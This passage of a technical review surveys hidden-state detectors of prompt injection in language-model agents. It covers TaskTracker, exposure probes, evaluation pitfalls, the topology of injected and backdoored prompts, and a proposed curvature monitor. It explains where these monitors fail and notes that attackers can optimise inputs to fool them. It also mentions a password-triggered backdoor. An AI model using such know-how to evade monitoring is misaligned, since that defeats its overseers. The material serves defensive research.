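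Other signals in the hidden states detect injections well, at least on the tests their developers chose. TaskTracker, the detector that Abdelnabi and colleagues built, uses the conversation as its own baseline:

1. Give the model the user's request, followed by a fixed text asking it to list the requests it is about to carry out. Record the hidden state at the last token.
2. Repeat this with the external document added to the request.
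3. Subtract the first hidden state from the second.
4. Give the difference to a linear classifier trained on documents with and without added instructions.

The subtraction removes much of what the user's request contributes, so the classifier doesn't need a model of what users normally ask for. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the classifier only on harmless added instructions, then tested it on malicious requests and jailbreaks as well. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 at the best layer of every model, but only 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer.

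A harder test used ordinary questions. Some documents contained a direct request to answer a second question about the same paragraph. Others included the same question in the prose, introduced it with words such as "you may be wondering", and then answered it. In the smallest model, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.58 at the two earliest layers tested and about 0.99 at the three later ones. At the later layers, requests can therefore be distinguished from mentions of the same question, but this does not identify who had the authority to make the request.

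Plainer wording weakened the signal. A second version of TaskTracker measures a learned distance between the hidden states before and after the model reads the document. In Llama-3 8B, this distance averaged 0.20 for clean documents, 0.67 for injections that began only with "please answer the following", and 1.30 for injections that began with a sentence urging the model to follow them.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tracked this distance word by word. It began to rise where the injected instruction started and kept rising as the model processed more of the instruction. Hidden states moving in a straight line would also raise the distance, so the rise isn't evidence of curvature.

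### Probes for exposure

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (August 2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues applied probes to agents, which work over many turns and read text returned by tools. They used AgentDojo, a simulation of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The probes detect *exposure*, meaning that the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the model obeys it.

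Dong and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using the hidden state at the point where the model's reply begins. In the strictest test, none of the tasks, attacks or system instructions had appeared in the probes' training data. The AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979, compared with averages of 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions. They chose the best layer using the same test data, so these figures are slightly optimistic. A probe on Qwen3-8B also worked on conversations from other models, which suggests that a small open model could screen text for a closed one.

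A high AUROC can be misleading. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe for a web agent that separated injections from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.998, but separated real injections from scrambled ones with an AUROC of only 0.489. Curvature might do even worse on the second comparison, because shuffled passages straighten less than natural ones and so could score as more anomalous than real injections.

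In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (October 2026), Kale and Vishwanath found a similar weakness in six text-only agents. The negative examples in the standard AgentDojo evaluation are other moments in the attacked conversations, so the positive examples differ from them in timing and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on only seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model.

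They then compared each attack with its *clean twin*, the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. Against clean twins, the standard probe's median AUROC in familiar applications fell from 0.99 to 0.87. They also replaced the injections with harmless notices in the same format, and with harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Finally, they trained a new probe whose negative examples included clean twins and harmless notices, and whose positive examples included plain-text attacks.

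| Share flagged (median of six models) | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notices in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

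The new training data removed most of the false alarms, but in new applications the probe missed 42 per cent of plain-text attacks, which are the closest to ordinary language. The threshold explains some of these misses, since the new probe still ranked plain-text attacks above their clean counterparts better than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). A simple classifier that used only the words of the tool output did about as well as the new probe on formatted attacks but caught fewer plain-text ones. Hidden states may therefore be most useful when an injection has no conspicuous format.

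### Attacks that fail and attacks that work

A detector can flag injected instructions and still miss the ones the model follows. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five internal signals on 2,000 attacks per model, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The 1,000 harmless controls used the same template as the attacks, a trusted task followed by external content. Another model judged twice, independently, whether each response had followed the injected instruction, and cases where the two judgements disagreed were checked again. The table gives the AUROC for each group of attacks against the same controls.

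| Signal | What it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Signs of injected text at the final token | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-lens | Attack-related words that the hidden states favour | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | Loss of attention to the trusted task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role probe | Resemblance to system instructions | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
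| Exposure probe | Signs of exposure just before the reply | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks, while the other three signals were better at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easier for the model to recognise and reject. But recognition doesn't guarantee a safe response. They cite Dong and colleagues' analysis of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. In 47 per cent of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

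The controls in this comparison use the same template as the attacks but different documents, so differences in subject and source could still help a detector. Also, 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma failed at first and succeeded only after Gupta and Tembey strengthened them with the same kind of added wording. A detector that responded to that wording would seem to track success. This can't explain much of the pattern in Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks had such additions.

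Curvature wasn't among the five signals, and it could fall on either side. If it reflects the model's uncertainty, it might be greatest when an injection openly conflicts with the user's request, and small when the model shifts smoothly to following the attacker's instructions. A curvature monitor would then mostly catch attacks that were going to fail anyway. This is speculation, but a test of curvature should report successful and failed attacks separately.

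Yu and colleagues asked at which layers a signal about authority affects behaviour. They first trained probes to distinguish commands from data in 1,440 prompts per model. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between a command's role and its quotation marks after training. The probes still had an AUROC of 0.92 in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier based on length, position, punctuation and format scored 0.51.

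They then used 100 pairs of requests, one for a weather tool and one for a calculator. At the last token before Qwen's choice, they replaced the hidden state's component along the probe study's command–data direction with the component from the other request. The swap never changed the choice at layers 8, 12 or 16, although probes could already detect the role in earlier layers. At layers 18, 20 and 22 it changed 82, 96 and 98 per cent of the choices.

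Those results need careful interpretation because both requests in each pair were authorised. The requests differed in the tool they needed, not in their role, so the direction must also carry information about the tool. Still, the experiment shows that a readable signal can have little effect on behaviour at one layer and a large effect a few layers later. A curvature monitor tuned to the layers with the most straightening might likewise be reading layers where the signal has little effect on behaviour.

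### The shape of many prompts

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied the geometry of injections directly, using TaskTracker's data and the same six models. They also fine-tuned two of the models with a backdoor that made them give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a password. They took the last token's hidden state at each layer, so 4,096 prompts gave a cloud of 4,096 points per layer.

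They analysed these clouds with *persistent homology*. The method links every pair of points closer together than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. Each point starts alone, then points join into clusters, clusters merge, and loops of linked points appear and later fill in. The method records the distance at which each event happens.

With injected prompts, the clusters generally merged at larger distances, and the clouds had fewer loops, which lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression" because there are fewer features, although the points themselves are usually further apart. A simple classifier separated clean clouds from injected ones perfectly, but each of its examples was a cloud of thousands of prompts, all clean or all injected. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well one could judge a single prompt.

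Topological compression doesn't imply that curvature rises or falls. The cloud has one point per prompt and no order, while curvature depends on successive tokens within a prompt. If we shifted all of a prompt's hidden states by the same vector, and used a different vector for each prompt, we could give the cloud any shape without changing any prompt's curvature.

Even the differences in topological measures change sign between layers. In Phi-3 3.8B, clean point clouds had 59, 49 and 117 more loops than injected ones at layers 8, 16 and 24, but 136 fewer at layer 32. In the backdoored Mistral model, loops formed at larger distances without the password in the early layers, but at larger distances with the password in the late layers.

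The sign can also depend on how the model responds. For each prompt, Fay and colleagues took the 30 nearest neighbours and calculated the ratio of their variation outside the main direction to their variation along it. In the middle layers of a Llama-3 model, this ratio was higher than normal for injections the model followed or ignored, and lower for those it refused.

Suppose curvature behaved similarly, averaging 0.75 standard deviations above normal for injections the model follows and 0.75 below for those it refuses. With a 1 per cent false-positive rate, a monitor that flags only high curvature would catch 6 per cent of the followed injections and 0.1 per cent of the refused ones. A monitor that flags both unusually high and low curvature would catch about 3 per cent of each. The developer has to choose between them before the model responds, and can't assume that curvature will shift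 in the same direction as it does in another layer or model.

### The same conversation with and without the passage

The comparison that suits curvature best is between the same conversation with and without the external passage. The hidden states before the passage are identical in both versions. If the developer puts a fixed closing text at the end, as TaskTracker does, its tokens are identical too. The score is the change in that text's mean angle:

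$$\Delta = \bar c_{\text{with}} - \bar c_{\text{without}}$$

Differences in vocabulary, punctuation and tokenisation can't affect $\Delta$ directly, since both averages cover the same tokens. A closing text of 30 tokens gives 28 angles. The extra computation is small because the model has already processed the shared beginning and only has to process the closing text twice.

The subtraction could also make small effects easier to see. If the mean angle varies between conversations with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both versions, and the two versions have a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of $\Delta$ is

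$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

This is smaller than $\sigma$ only if $r$ is above 0.5. With an $r$ of 0.9, an effect size of 0.75 would become 1.68, and detection at a 1 per cent false-positive rate would rise from 6 to 26 per cent. The value of $r$ for curvature is unknown.

A harmless passage can also change the curvature of the closing text, so the normal range of $\Delta$ has to be measured on conversations with harmless passages. Some of those passages should contain instructions to human readers, which caused many of the false alarms in Kale and Vishwanath's study. Researchers can also compare a poisoned document with its clean version, or with a copy that has a harmless insertion of equal length. A deployed monitor can't do this because it never sees the clean version, but it does have the conversation from before the document arrived.

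Kale and Vishwanath note that an attacker who knows that a monitor reads hidden states can optimise an input to make those states look harmless. The method could also fail to detect an injection that was not optimised this way. If an injection moves all the hidden states of the closing text by the same vector, TaskTracker's classifier may detect the shift easily while $\Delta$ stays at zero. A test should therefore run both detectors on the same conversations and count the injections that only curvature detects.
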